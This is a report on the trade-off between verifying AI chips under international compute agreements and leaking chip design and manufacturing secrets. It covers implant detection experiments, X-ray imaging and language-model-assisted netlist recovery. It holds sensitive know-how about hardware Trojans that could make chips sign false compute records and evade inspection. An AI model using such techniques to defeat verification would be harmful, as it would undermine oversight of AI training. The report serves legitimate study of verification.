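# Leakage of proprietary chip design secrets through inspection by a rival

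## What a chip inspection looks at and what the owner stands to lose

A chip inspection examines a finished chip, or its design files, to check whether the circuits match the maker's description. Companies routinely examine chips to trace faults and to gather evidence for intellectual property lawsuits. States have another reason to inspect chips, because a chip can contain a hidden circuit that works against the people who rely on it, and sometimes looking inside is the only dependable way to rule that out. But a close look also teaches the inspector how the chip works and, to some extent, how to make one.

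Suppose two rival states agree on limits for training large AI systems. State A designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres. State B has no people in those data centres, so the agreement relies on a feature inside each chip that records the chip's work and signs the record. If A's engineers have added a circuit that signs false records, B will believe that A is complying. B therefore asks to take some chips apart and read the design files. A objects that those files took years of work and that B's own chip industry could use them.

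Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that the heaviest hardware checks are necessary when the state being checked operates chips from suppliers that the checking state distrusts. They warn that such checks may force significant disclosures of design secrets, though the loss may be smaller than it first looks. Here, the owner is the firm or state whose chip or design is inspected, and the inspector is the rival or someone acting for it.

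### From source code to silicon

Engineers first describe a digital chip in register-transfer level (RTL) code, written in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The code specifies what each register (a small group of storage elements) holds and how the logic changes its contents from one tick of the clock to the next. Because RTL has named modules and a visible structure, a trained reader can follow it much as a programmer follows software. A competitor who obtained it would learn what the chip does and how its designers divided up the work. The competitor could also edit the code and have the chip built in a different factory, since RTL does not depend on any one manufacturing process. *GNN4IP* (2021), which presents a method for spotting copied designs, states that RTL is hard to protect because a thief can alter the source slightly and pass it on in a later, less readable form.

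Software then turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) likens this step to compiling a program. To optimise the design, the software merges and shares logic across the boundaries that the engineers drew. Botero, Wilson and colleagues point out in their 2020 tutorial, *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering*, that the result no longer shows the design's hierarchy or the purpose of its blocks. A competitor with the netlist has the complete logic but must work out which of several million gates make up, say, the arithmetic unit.

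Next, placement and routing software gives every gate a position and draws the wires. The gates come from a library of standard cells, ready-made pieces that recur all over the chip. The output is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer, usually in a format called GDSII. Anyone who can trace the wires in a layout can recover the netlist from it. The layout also shows the cells' positions, which preserve some of the structure that the netlist lost, because the software places cells that work together near each other to keep wires short. *LADA* (Xu and Pagliarini, 2026) used these positions to help sort storage elements back into their original registers and did better than an established method that used the netlist alone.

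Most large chip designs include blocks bought from other companies. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) lists RTL, netlist and finished layout as the three forms in which these blocks arrive. An owner who lets a rival inspect a design may therefore also expose its suppliers' secrets.

The layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry adjusts the layout's shapes so that they will print correctly, then prepares masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one printing step. A competitor who obtained the masks could therefore learn something about the foundry's printing methods as well as the owner's circuit. The foundry shines light through the masks to print the patterns on a silicon wafer. After hundreds of steps of printing, etching and depositing material, it cuts the wafer into dies and packages them.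 After testing, someone loads the chip's secret data, such as cryptographic keys. The finished chip thus contains the layout in physical form and sometimes the keys as well. Botero and colleagues note that electron microscopes can read one-time fuses, which some chips use for storage, while the charges in flash memory are hard to read without disturbing them.

By this point one outside firm, the foundry, already has the layout. *ASSURE* (2020) proposes a way to lock designs because a rogue foundry employee could work out the chip's function from the files and steal it. How much an outsider gains also depends on what it already has. *Best of Both Worlds* (2018) describes an attacker who buys last year's chip on the open market, recovers its layout, compares it with the new one and studies only the parts that differ. A rival state that has taken apart the previous generation could likewise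 use an inspection of the current one to study only what has changed.

### Circuit design and process know-how

A finished chip contains two kinds of secret, the circuit design and the process know-how, which often belong to different companies. The circuit design is everything from the RTL to the layout. Process know-how is the knowledge of how to manufacture the chip, including the materials, dimensions, order of steps, machine settings and share of chips that work. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which the design house draws the layout and the foundry keeps the process knowledge and pays for the equipment. When an inspector opens a chip, the foundry may therefore lose secrets even though it is not a party to the dispute.

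An inspector learns almost nothing about the manufacturing process from reading RTL, but learns about it early on when cutting into the silicon. To photograph a chip's layers, the inspector has to remove them one at a time, which engineers call delayering. A common first step is to slice straight down through one sample, which destroys it. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, explains that the slice shows the material and thickness of each layer, which the inspector uses to choose a removal method. Even an inspector who wants only the circuit therefore learns facts about the process before seeing any gates. The owner could supply the thicknesses in writing, but that would give away the same facts.

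A slice of a finished die doesn't directly record the temperatures, timings and machine settings used to make it, and it can't show how many other dies on the wafer failed. The damage from an inspection depends on what the rival lacks. A state with an advanced factory but weaker designers would gain most from the circuit. One with good designers but an older factory would care more about the slice, though it would still have to work out the settings itself.

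### Implants and where they can enter

An implant, or hardware Trojan in the technical literature, is a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuits. Many implants have a trigger, which detects some rare event, and a payload, which then shuts the chip down, leaks a key or gives an intruder privileges. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that an attacker can design an implant to stay inactive during ordinary testing.

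An implant can be very small. Dorschel and colleagues swapped two standard cells in the layout of Ibex, a small processor core, for cells that perform the inverse function. As a result, the circuit that checks whether a program has permission to do something always granted it. The change needed no new wiring or extra space, though they made it only in the design files and did not manufacture the chip.

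An implant can get in at three places. The first is the design itself, through a dishonest employer, a disloyal engineer, a corrupted design tool or a block from an outside supplier. The second is on the way to the foundry, where someone who intercepts the layout file, or breaks into the portal that receives it, can alter cells before anyone makes a mask. The third is the factory, where an insider can change the files, the masks or the processing of the wafers. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, likewise holds that circuit implants cannot enter once a chip is in its package. Malicious software loaded later is a separate problem.

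Rekhi and colleagues also rate the threat from different groups of culprits. They give it a 10 when the designer, integrator and manufacturer all work together, an 8 without the manufacturer, and a 6 without the designer. These scores only rank the threats, but the reasoning about the designer is sound, because someone who knows the inside of the chip can pick a trigger that no test will ever hit. They rate the manufacturer lower because it has to add hardware to a finished layout, which makes the change easier to spot. The Ibex example weakens that part of the argument, since swapping two cells adds no hardware.

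### Does the chip match, and is the design honest?

An inspector has to establish whether the silicon matches its design file and whether the design itself contains undisclosed functions.

Matching requires images of the chip and a reference to compare them with, either a design file or a trusted chip. The reference can contain surprisingly little detail. In a German and Belgian experiment described in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) photographed the cell layer of four chips and compared the pictures with the design files, using only the outline and label of each cell from the files. They found 37 of 40 planted changes. The design files they released to other researchers, in the dataset *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, contain only those outlines, with anonymous codes in place of the cells' names. The codes are enough for this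 kind of comparison because identical codes mean identical cells.

However, the experiment rested on the assumption that the design house was honest and that only the factory or the courier might cheat. Dorschel and colleagues assume the same. That suits a company checking on its foundry, but not State B, whose reference file comes from State A. If A put the implant into the design, the file will contain it too, and the silicon will match.

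Someone judging the design has to read the RTL or the netlist and understand it well enough to say that nothing in it is malicious. Software is of limited help. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) planted implant-like patterns in netlists of realistic size, and the machine-learning detectors they tried missed them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit meets a specification, is laborious on complex designs.

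After reading some RTL and matching some silicon to a layout, the inspector still has to show that the layout came from that RTL. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The inspector can extract the circuit from the layout and compare it with the claimed netlist, or rerun the design software and check whether it produces the same layout. The software does not always give the same result twice, and rerunning it takes a lot of computing power. They cite an Amazon figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design. They list comparing a scanned layout with its source code as an open research problem.

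State B distrusts the designer, so it needs the whole chain, and here its interests conflict most directly with A's. To confirm that a particular gate is the one in the file, B needs the file and a picture sharp enough to tell that gate from its neighbours in the library. It also has to see the wiring to confirm it. Once B has done this across the chip, it holds the netlist, and a copyist would have taken much the same photographs. Showing B the RTL is worse for A, because a reader who understands a block well enough to clear it of backdoors also understands it well enough to reuse the idea. What an inspector needs still doesn't fully overlap with what a copyist wants. A copyist would like to know machine settings and yields, which no search for implants requires, and the anonymous codes in the Puschner dataset show that an inspector can sometimes do with less than a copyist would want.

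### Depths of inspection

How much an inspector finds and how much the owner reveals depend on how deep the inspection goes. For physical methods, the table below draws mainly on Botero and colleagues and on Huang's *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023).

| Depth | What it can find | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests: inputs and outputs, timing, power use | Chips that misbehave in ordinary use; larger implants that disturb the measurements | Behaviour and performance, which any buyer can measure |
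| X-ray of the package | A die of the wrong size, or wires out of place | Die size and the position of the bond wires; little about the transistors |
| Cell layer only, under an electron microscope | Added or swapped cells, except those that look alike | Position, size and appearance of every cell, but not the wiring above |
| All layers, one after another | Changed wiring as well as changed cells | The layout and, with further work, the netlist; material and thickness of each layer |
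| RTL | Implants from the design stage, if the reader recognises them; none from the factory | Function and structure in a form that a rival can edit and reuse; almost nothing about the process |

Outside tests don't reveal the chip's internal design, so the owner loses nothing, but this also makes them weak at finding tampering. Botero and colleagues explain that slight variation between chips of the same design, together with measurement noise, hides the effect of a small implant. Even photographs of every layer can miss some changes. A factory can change how a transistor behaves by altering its doping, the traces of other elements mixed into the silicon, and Huang notes that most forms of inspection, including ordinary electron microscopy, will not show this. Dorschel and colleagues mention special microscope techniques that can, but expect them to be costly across a whole die.

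Some methods fall between the rows. Huang shines infrared light through the back of a chip, where the silicon is transparent, and photographs the reflection with a modified camera. In one picture, each pixel covers about 1.7 micrometres, while a logic gate in a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the picture shows memories, input and output circuits, and areas of logic, but not individual gates. Such an image would reveal a large extra circuit but give a rival little more than a floor plan.

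The infrared method also works on a chip already soldered into a product. Electron microscopy of the cells or the wiring destroys what it examines, so the inspector can only verify samples and infer that the chips in use are the same. X-ray ptychography, which reconstructs a three-dimensional map from the way X-rays scatter, leaves the chip intact but needs a light source the size of a building. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, its resolution was until recently about 15 nanometres, too coarse for the transistors in modern chips. A 2024 experiment reached 4 nanometres on a commercial chip of the seven-nanometre generation. At that resolution the inspector can see much of what delayering would have shown, so the owner's secrets are no safer even though the chip survives.

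Most of the public evidence for the electron-microscope rows comes from older chips. Karadağ and colleagues found only four publications on reverse engineering chips at 22 nanometres or below, sizes that factories began producing around 2012. They found none on the type of transistor that factories introduced around 2022.

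## Experiments in finding implants, and how much of the design they used

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of 40 planted changes using very little of the design files, which matters to an owner deciding how much to show an inspector.

### The 2023 experiment

Thorben Moos, one of the researchers, had designed the chips during his doctorate at Ruhr University Bochum and had a factory make them, so the team had both the design files and the chips. They couldn't add circuits to a finished chip, so Moos altered the files instead, as the university's March 2023 press release, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, explains. The others then had to find the differences between the files and the chips without knowing what to look for or where. This tests detection about as well as altering the chips would, since the software only looks for mismatches.

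The red team made ten changes to each file, at random positions. In four places it replaced a working cell in the file with a filler cell, a blank piece that plugs a gap, so that the chip would look as if the factory had added logic in empty space. In six other places it substituted a different working cell of the same size, to imitate a swap. Altogether it changed 40 of 3,410,580 cells.

The cells lie at the bottom of a chip, beneath the wiring. The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back until it reached the cells, then took several thousand overlapping pictures with a scanning electron microscope (SEM). Working from the back meant the team didn't have to remove the wiring layer by layer, but also that nobody checked the wiring.

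Software stitched the pictures together and laid the outlines from the file over them. To find added cells, it looked for vias, the short vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in working cells but are absent from filler cells. To find swaps, it took one example of each cell type from the chip and compared every other cell with the same label to it. The blue team therefore didn't need a drawing of how each cell should look.

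The results below are from Puschner and colleagues. The sizes in nanometres are names for generations of manufacturing process, and smaller sizes are newer. A false alarm is an untouched cell that the software flagged.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area photographed | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
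| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for swapped cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |
| Computing time for detection | about 2 hours | about 3 hours | about 5 hours | about 4 hours |

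All three misses were swaps on the 28 nm chip. Six swaps per chip is too small a sample to give a precise rate, but the false alarms were also concentrated on the 28 nm chip, which had 360 of the 517, or 70 per cent, although it had only 43 per cent of the cells. Debris caused some of the problems, affecting 161 cells across the four chips. At 28 nm, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row. According to Ruhr University Bochum, the researchers expect better results from a clean room and from microscopes built for photographing chips.

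### What the redacted file hid

The design files that Puschner and colleagues released leave out all the wiring, as well as the transistors and vias inside the cells. A rival cannot work out from the remaining labelled rectangles how the gates connect, and so cannot tell what the circuit does.

The file still reveals the number of cells, the size and position of each, and which ones are filler. The anonymous codes also reveal how often each type recurs. A rival could see how densely the designers packed the chip and where the regular blocks are, and could guess that the widest outlines are mostly storage elements. Xu and Pagliarini's results with cell positions suggest that placement has some value to a rival copying the design, although they had more information than the outlines alone.

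The codes are also easy to undo for anyone who has pictures of the chip and knows the cell library. Identifying one cell identifies every copy, and on the 65 nm chip a single type of buffer, a gate that strengthens a signal, appears 13,235 times. The library usually comes from the foundry, whose other customers may have it too. Dorschel and colleagues note that a designer with access to detailed library files could take the cells' via patterns from them without photographing a chip. A rival that has used the same foundry process may therefore already know the patterns needed to undo the codes.

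A bigger limit is that the redaction protects only the file, not the chip. Under the microscope, the inspector sees the inside of every cell, including the via patterns that the owner removed from the file. Even the public dataset includes the full SEM images alongside the redacted layouts. The redaction also doesn't stop an inspector from recovering the whole netlist by stripping and tracing the wiring of another sample.

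Withholding the full GDSII file is still worthwhile, because someone can copy it in minutes, whereas a rival who has only the chip must spend months at a microscope and then clean up the errors. But State A would also have to control who operates the microscope and what happens to the pictures, perhaps by having a sealed machine make the comparison and release only the result.

### The 2026 reanalysis

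In March 2026, Dorschel and colleagues returned to the same images and redacted files with a different way of comparing cells. Their software reduces each cell to the positions of its vias. To make a pattern for each cell type, it lines up 50 copies and keeps only the vias that appear in most of them, so a speck of dust on one copy drops out. It then flags a cell if another type's pattern fits it clearly better than the pattern of the type in the file.

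Dorschel and colleagues tried this on the 24 swapped cells and found them all, including the three missed in 2023. The 2023 software had already found all 16 added cells, so together the two methods found all 40 changes. False alarms for swaps fell from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, but rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip. On the 65 nm chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest running the old method alongside the new one where this happens.

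This test was easier than the first. Three of the six authors had worked on the 2023 study, whose appendix shows pictures of the planted cells, so the team could tune its method with the answers available. The team also had a second try at a fixed set of images, which an inspector in the field may not get.

Even so, the result is good news for owners. Better software resolved the three misses at 28 nm without the sharper pictures or fuller reference they had seemed to require. An ordinary laptop located the vias on the 28 nm chip in about 20 hours, and a person spent another two to four hours checking the patterns.

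False alarms can also lead to disclosure. In a laboratory, a person looks at each flagged cell and dismisses most of them. Between rivals, if the pictures don't explain a flag, B has a reason to ask what the cell contains, and A must either show the drawing or look guilty. This might be tolerable with 91 flags, but with more than 5,000, B could ask about much of the chip and claim a technical reason each time.

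Some cells with different functions look alike in such images, and software can't tell them apart if their images are identical. The 2023 score gives little idea of how much this matters, because the red team picked its swaps at random, which a real attacker wouldn't do. Dorschel and colleagues found more look-alikes at 28 nm than on the older chips and predict that the problem will get worse as features shrink. They had only one library at each size, too few to measure a trend, so the prediction is a reasonable guess.

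The owner can remove most of this problem before the chip is made. Dorschel and colleagues laid out a 28 nm processor core again after barring the design software from using the indistinguishable cells. The new version was 0.013 per cent larger, used 0.022 per cent more power and had 0.047 per cent worse timing. If someone later put one of the barred cells into the chip, it would no longer look like any other cell in the design. These are very small drawbacks for an owner who wants to keep an inspector away from the wiring. Someone must first examine the foundry's library to find the look-alikes, but one examination serves every chip that uses the library.

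### What a closer look gives away

That remedy comes too late for chips already in use, and an owner might refuse it. The inspector must then either accept the gap or inspect the chip more closely, and any closer inspection reveals more about the design or the process.

Taking sharper pictures is the mildest step. It reduces noise but also gives more exact dimensions for the features in each cell, which is information about the foundry's process. Dorschel and colleagues don't expect sharper pictures to solve the problem of look-alike cells, because the cells themselves are similar.

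The inspector could also expose the lowest layer of wiring to tell apart some cells that otherwise look alike. Others would remain in doubt because they have their contacts in the same places and differ little or not at all on that layer. Exposing this layer is also harder, because it contains several materials that come away at different rates. The owner would also have to reveal part of the wiring to the inspector.

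The costly methods that show doping can distinguish some of the remaining pairs. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes such a step in the inspection of a fairly modern chip. The silicon is thinned from the back to less than five micrometres, and an SEM can then show regions with different doping by their brightness while the wiring is still intact. These regions help to distinguish the two types of transistor and to identify the power and ground lines deeper in the chip, which is useful both for finding an altered cell and for rebuilding the circuit. Next, a gas removes the remaining silicon and an ion beam removes the wiring one layer at a time. The article lists security, intellectual property investigations and design checks as uses for the same procedure.

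Of these methods, X-ray imaging does the most both to detect implants and to reveal the design. *The Naked Chip*, a magazine article by two of the method's developers (Levi and Aeppli, 2022), carries the line "No trade secret or hardware trojan can hide". They and their colleagues first cut a cylinder 10 micrometres wide out of an Intel processor that had cost about $50. X-ray images of it showed the copper wiring in three dimensions, along with flaws in the connections between layers and the roughness of the copper's surface. Similar samples from other companies' chips revealed much about how each had been manufactured. The team then built an instrument that can scan a flat chip without cutting it, and tried it on a 16 nm chip. They put a small flaw into the design file for the lowest wiring layer, much as the Bochum team had done with cells, and the flaw was obvious when they compared the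 file with the scan.

That is one flaw in one layer, planted by people who knew it was there, so it is much weaker evidence of detection than the 2023 experiment. It does cover wiring, which the Bochum images did not. The image that exposed the flaw also showed the wiring around it, so the inspector could not have seen the flaw without seeing that part of the design. Levi and Aeppli expect later versions to identify the materials in a chip as well, and perhaps to measure strain in the silicon, both of which would reveal process know-how. In *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), an announcement from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school, Levi looks forward to companies offering non-destructive reverse engineering, and even manufacture of the copied chip, as a service.

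For now, the slowness of scanning protects the owner. Levi and Aeppli's team took 60 hours to scan an area 40 micrometres wide at a resolution of 19 nanometres. At that rate, a chip one centimetre square would take more than 400 years. The team thinks that brighter sources and better optics could one day raise the supply of X-rays 10,000-fold, which would cut this to a few weeks if scanning speed rose by the same factor. The record image of 2024, at a resolution of 4 nanometres, covers a piece less than 5 micrometres across. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* says that the researchers cut the piece out with an ion beam, so the chip did not stay whole. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which Physics Today reports could in theory fall to one. A year later, the same group wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips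 and colleagues, 2025) that such methods lack the throughput to inspect microchips on a large scale.

The choice of software also affects how much usable material an inspector leaves with, even when the photographs and the changes being sought are the same. *DEEP-LENS* (Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) uses a neural network to turn noisy SEM pictures of the cell layer into clean drawings that resemble a design file. It detected altered shapes with over 91 per cent accuracy by comparing the drawings with the original layout. An inspector who works this way ends up with a redrawn copy of part of the layout, even if the chip has not been altered. The Bochum software only has to produce a list of suspicious cells.

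### Newer chips and dishonest designers

Current AI chips are made with processes several generations newer than 28 nm, and there seems to be no published experiment like Bochum's at 7 nm or below. In the closest work, DiBattista and colleagues took 10 nm chips apart and the 4-nanometre X-ray picture showed a fragment of a 7 nm chip, but neither involved a search for planted changes. Maitra and colleagues did test detection in 2026, but on a small processor from an internet-connected device, and they photographed about 0.2 per cent of its die.

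Large chips also take a long time to photograph. The blue team needed about 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that pace, one microscope would take about five months to cover a square centimetre, and large AI chips are several times bigger. Specialised microscopes would be faster, but smaller features require more detailed pictures. An inspector short of time would probably examine only selected areas, as Levi and Aeppli recommend for high-resolution X-ray scans. To choose those areas sensibly, B would need to know the locations of the root of trust (the part that holds the chip's keys and authenticates its software) and the circuits that record the chip's work. A would therefore have to supply a labelled floor plan, which the redacted file leaves out.

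Puschner and colleagues, like Dorschel and colleagues, assume that the designer is honest. This assumption limits both studies more than the age of the chips does. The anonymous codes let an inspector confirm that all cells with the same code match each other, but not what those cells do or whether the circuit built from them should be there. Even with better microscopes, B could rely on such a comparison only after someone it trusted had read the full design and confirmed that the redacted file came from it.

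## Experiments in recovering a design from images of a chip

The Bochum team photographed the cells but not the wiring. Recovering the circuit requires both, because the same gates can do very different things depending on how they connect. A laboratory first turns the chip into a netlist, which lists the gates and their connections, and analysts then work out what the netlist does.

### From package to netlist

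A laboratory usually dissolves a plastic package with acid, or mills off the lid of a metal one. It then removes the chip's layers one at a time with liquid chemicals, polishing, plasma or ion beams, and photographs each layer. The surface has to stay flat, and the operator has to stop at the right depth, because going slightly too far damages the layer below.

As in the Bochum experiment, an SEM takes overlapping pictures of each layer, and software stitches them together and aligns the stitched layers with one another. Software also marks which pixels belong to wires, vias and transistors, which researchers once did by hand on printed photographs. To recognise the cells, a program compares each patch of the picture with images of known cells. Without the cell library, someone has to build one from patterns that recur on the chip and work out each cell's function from its transistors. A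 program then follows the wires and vias from cell to cell and writes out the netlist.

The table below draws on Karadağ and colleagues. Its last two rows cover the analysis of the finished netlist.

| Step | Who or what does the work | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and delayering | Skilled operators, with some software to estimate thickness | Uneven removal leaves residue or wears away part of a layer |
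| Imaging | The microscope, with settings that an operator chooses | Dust, electrical charge on the surface, poor settings |
| Stitching and stacking | Mostly software | Pictures or layers slightly out of line |
| Recognising wires, vias and cells | Software, with people labelling examples and correcting results | Close or rough wires appear to touch; faint ones appear broken |
| Extracting the netlist | Software | Earlier mistakes become wrong connections |
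| Identifying blocks of gates | Many separate programs that are hard to combine; experts check the results | Wrong boundaries between blocks |
| Understanding the whole design | Experts, largely by hand | Few researchers have studied this step |

One misread pixel can make two separate wires appear connected. Programs catch some of these mistakes by looking for features that the manufacturing process doesn't allow, such as a wire that is too thin, but people still have to correct the rest. Machine learning has made recognition faster but hasn't solved this problem. A model trained on images of one chip often does badly on another because the shapes, materials and brightness differ, and labelled images for retraining are scarce.

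Karadağ and colleagues therefore say that a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip. An owner could make copying harder by handing over only a few chips, though this doesn't help if the rival can buy more on the open market. Handing over fewer chips would also weaken the inspection, since the rival wants to check as many as it can.

### The state of public research

Karadağ and colleagues surveyed 187 papers, of which 87 are about recovering netlists from chips, 77 about analysing netlists, and 23 about FPGAs, which are chips that a user can rewire by loading a file. Most of the work on chip images covers the generations from 180 to 28 nanometres, though 39 papers omit the generation. The survey cites few papers on newer chips. One from 2021 extracted the transistors of a 14-nanometre chip and the contacts just above them, which is far less than the full wiring.

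Nobody has established an error-free method, even for the older generations. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that academic researchers do not seem able to recover a design from the newer chips, which use fin-shaped transistors called FinFETs. A complete public recovery of a current AI chip's design therefore seems a long way off.

Other researchers can rarely check the existing results. Only 31 of the 187 papers claimed to share code or data. Karadağ and colleagues got 20 tools to run, 14 of them only after fixing something, and reproduced key results from seven papers. Only one of those seven papers uses microscope images of chips. Most of the failures came from missing materials, such as images or test circuits, so they don't show that the original results were wrong. But a chip design's owner can't rely on published accuracy figures to predict how much of the design a rival would recover.

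The survey left out technical reports and anything without peer review, and it could not cover work that companies and governments keep secret. Better equipment alone makes a large difference. Botero and colleagues describe multi-beam electron microscopes, which cost several times as much as ordinary ones and can produce petabytes of images in a day. A state with such machines and experienced staff could be well ahead of universities.

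### X-ray images

Because X-rays pass through a chip's layers, they could remove the need to strip those layers away, which is the most delicate part of this work. In ptychography, an X-ray beam hits the sample at a series of overlapping spots. A detector records how the X-rays scatter at each spot, and a computer finds the picture that fits all the recordings. Researchers then turn the sample, repeat the scan and combine the pictures into a three-dimensional map.

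Researchers achieved the 4-nanometre resolution of the 2024 image by correcting for a wobble in the beam. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute, they replaced each long exposure with many short ones, sorted these by beam position and added up those that matched. The piece they scanned was tiny, and at the same pace a square centimetre would take about 18,000 years, or more than 450 years with the fortyfold speed-up that Physics Today reported might be possible.

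Newer instruments are faster but have lower resolution. The US Department of Energy's *One Day’s Work in an Hour* (2026) describes an X-ray microscope at Brookhaven National Laboratory that makes a full three-dimensional image in about an hour instead of a day. It resolved details of just under 20 nanometres in a piece of microelectronics, which is too coarse for the transistors in a current chip but fine enough for much of the upper wiring. Aidukas and colleagues are also working on faster scans that make use of a chip's flat, regular layers.

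All of these instruments need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) instead used a modified electron microscope at the US standards agency NIST, fitted with a better detector. They mapped about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours. The same region had previously taken 240 hours. The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres, which is fine enough for that chip's wires but far too coarse for a modern chip.

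Many of these experiments also damaged the chip during preparation. Fonseca and colleagues ground their chip down to six layers of circuitry and coated it with platinum. *BeST* (2026), which tests a new way of reconstructing such images, exposed the die of a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller and thinned it from the back before scanning part of it at a synchrotron in Hamburg. Levi and Aeppli's team came closer to non-destructive inspection when they scanned the 16-nanometre chip whole.

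At these speeds, X-rays are useful for examining a few places closely, such as where a wire is unclear in the electron microscope images. An owner who agrees to X-ray scans of selected spots reveals those spots in full detail, but not the whole netlist.

### Making sense of the gates

Even a complete netlist doesn't show where one block ends and the next begins, so a rival's analysts start by dividing the gates into groups. Storage elements in the same register usually share control signals and often sit close together on the chip. The analysts then compare each group with a library of known circuits, such as adders and counters, and can use a formal proof to confirm a match. After that, they work out how the blocks operate together over time. Almost all the published methods assume an error-free netlist, which a laboratory working from images can't supply.

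Published designs help a rival, which can add every openly available block to its library. Once it has matched these blocks, fewer gates remain to be identified, and the known blocks show what kind of data flows into the unknown ones. Published cell libraries also help. In August 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to work out what a small chip does from its layout alone, as described in its *Results from the ASIC puzzle*. The solvers van Driel and Post explain in *Reverse engineering an ASIC* that the cells' names identified the library, so they could look up every gate's function in its public documentation. Photographs don't show names, but a rival could recognise the cells of a public library by their shapes. When an owner uses public blocks, inspecting them reveals little that is secret, but their presence makes the owner's private circuits stand out more.

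### What language models add

Until recently, turning a netlist into a readable design depended on scarce experts. Several experiments from November 2026 tested whether large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, can do it instead.

*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) found that a language model usually fails when given the whole netlist at once. The paper's system first cuts the netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next contents of a group of related storage elements, such as the bits of one counter. A separate copy of the model rewrites each piece as short RTL. A checking program then either proves that the new version behaves exactly like the gates or returns an example where it doesn't, and the model can retry twice. If it still fails, the original gates stay in place. Other copies of the model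 join the pieces, and the program checks the result against the full netlist.

Efe and colleagues counted a run as a success if the RTL was provably equivalent and had lost more than 60 per cent of the netlist's basic logic operations. The system succeeded in 88 of 119 runs (74 per cent), compared with 7 of 152 attempts on whole netlists. A run with the low-cost model, Claude Haiku 5.5, typically cost less than a dollar.

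The circuits were small. The largest that the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, and it succeeded in one run out of four. An earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate part of an old Intel processor design in one of two runs, at about $25 a run. Size was not the only obstacle. Haiku failed in all ten of its runs on a 111-gate controller, which GPT-6.1-sol recovered in all three of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed three times on a 3,375-gate cipher.

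The recovered code also seems to be useful. Efe and colleagues asked Haiku questions about 42 equivalent versions of one circuit. It answered 44 per cent correctly for versions close to the netlist, 82 to 87 per cent for the more compact ones, and 79 per cent for the designer's own code. The circuit had only 105 gates, and it was the only one tested, but the result suggests that a rival with good recovered RTL may not be much worse off than one who stole the original, at least for understanding what a block does.

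The models' success may come partly from memory. Sonnet recovered a public communications circuit from its whole netlist in four of five attempts. When Efe and colleagues changed the circuit's behaviour in four places, Sonnet produced only gate-by-gate copies in all five attempts. The system that cuts the netlist into pieces recovered the altered version with Haiku in all three attempts, so its success didn't depend on prior exposure to the design. A rival using whole-netlist prompts would still find public blocks easier to recover than private ones.

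It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from AI rather than from better software in general. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest comparison, because earlier programs without a language model had attempted the same 30 contest circuits. Those programs recovered 23 and 26 of them, while *RTLREX* recovered all 30 and proved each result correct. When the automatic search found nothing for one circuit, the model requested a test of two numbers whose sum was close to 512. The test showed that the circuit treated 511 as 511 but 512 as minus 512. The model inferred, much as an expert would, that the circuit represented the sum as a signed ten-bit number. However, these circuits contain no storage elements, which makes them considerably easier to recover than a working processor.

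Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HWRE-Bench*, started one step earlier, with a layout. They used an open design kit for a 7-nanometre process to design an accelerator of about 1,900 gates for softmax, a calculation common in AI models. They then removed the internal names and gave the layout to Claude Opus 5.5. The model wrote its own program to extract the netlist, found and fixed a missing metal layer in its extraction, and produced RTL in under ten minutes. The RTL matched the original on every output over more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. Zhou and colleagues point out that a plain copy of the netlist would also have matched, so the match alone doesn't prove that the model understood the circuit.

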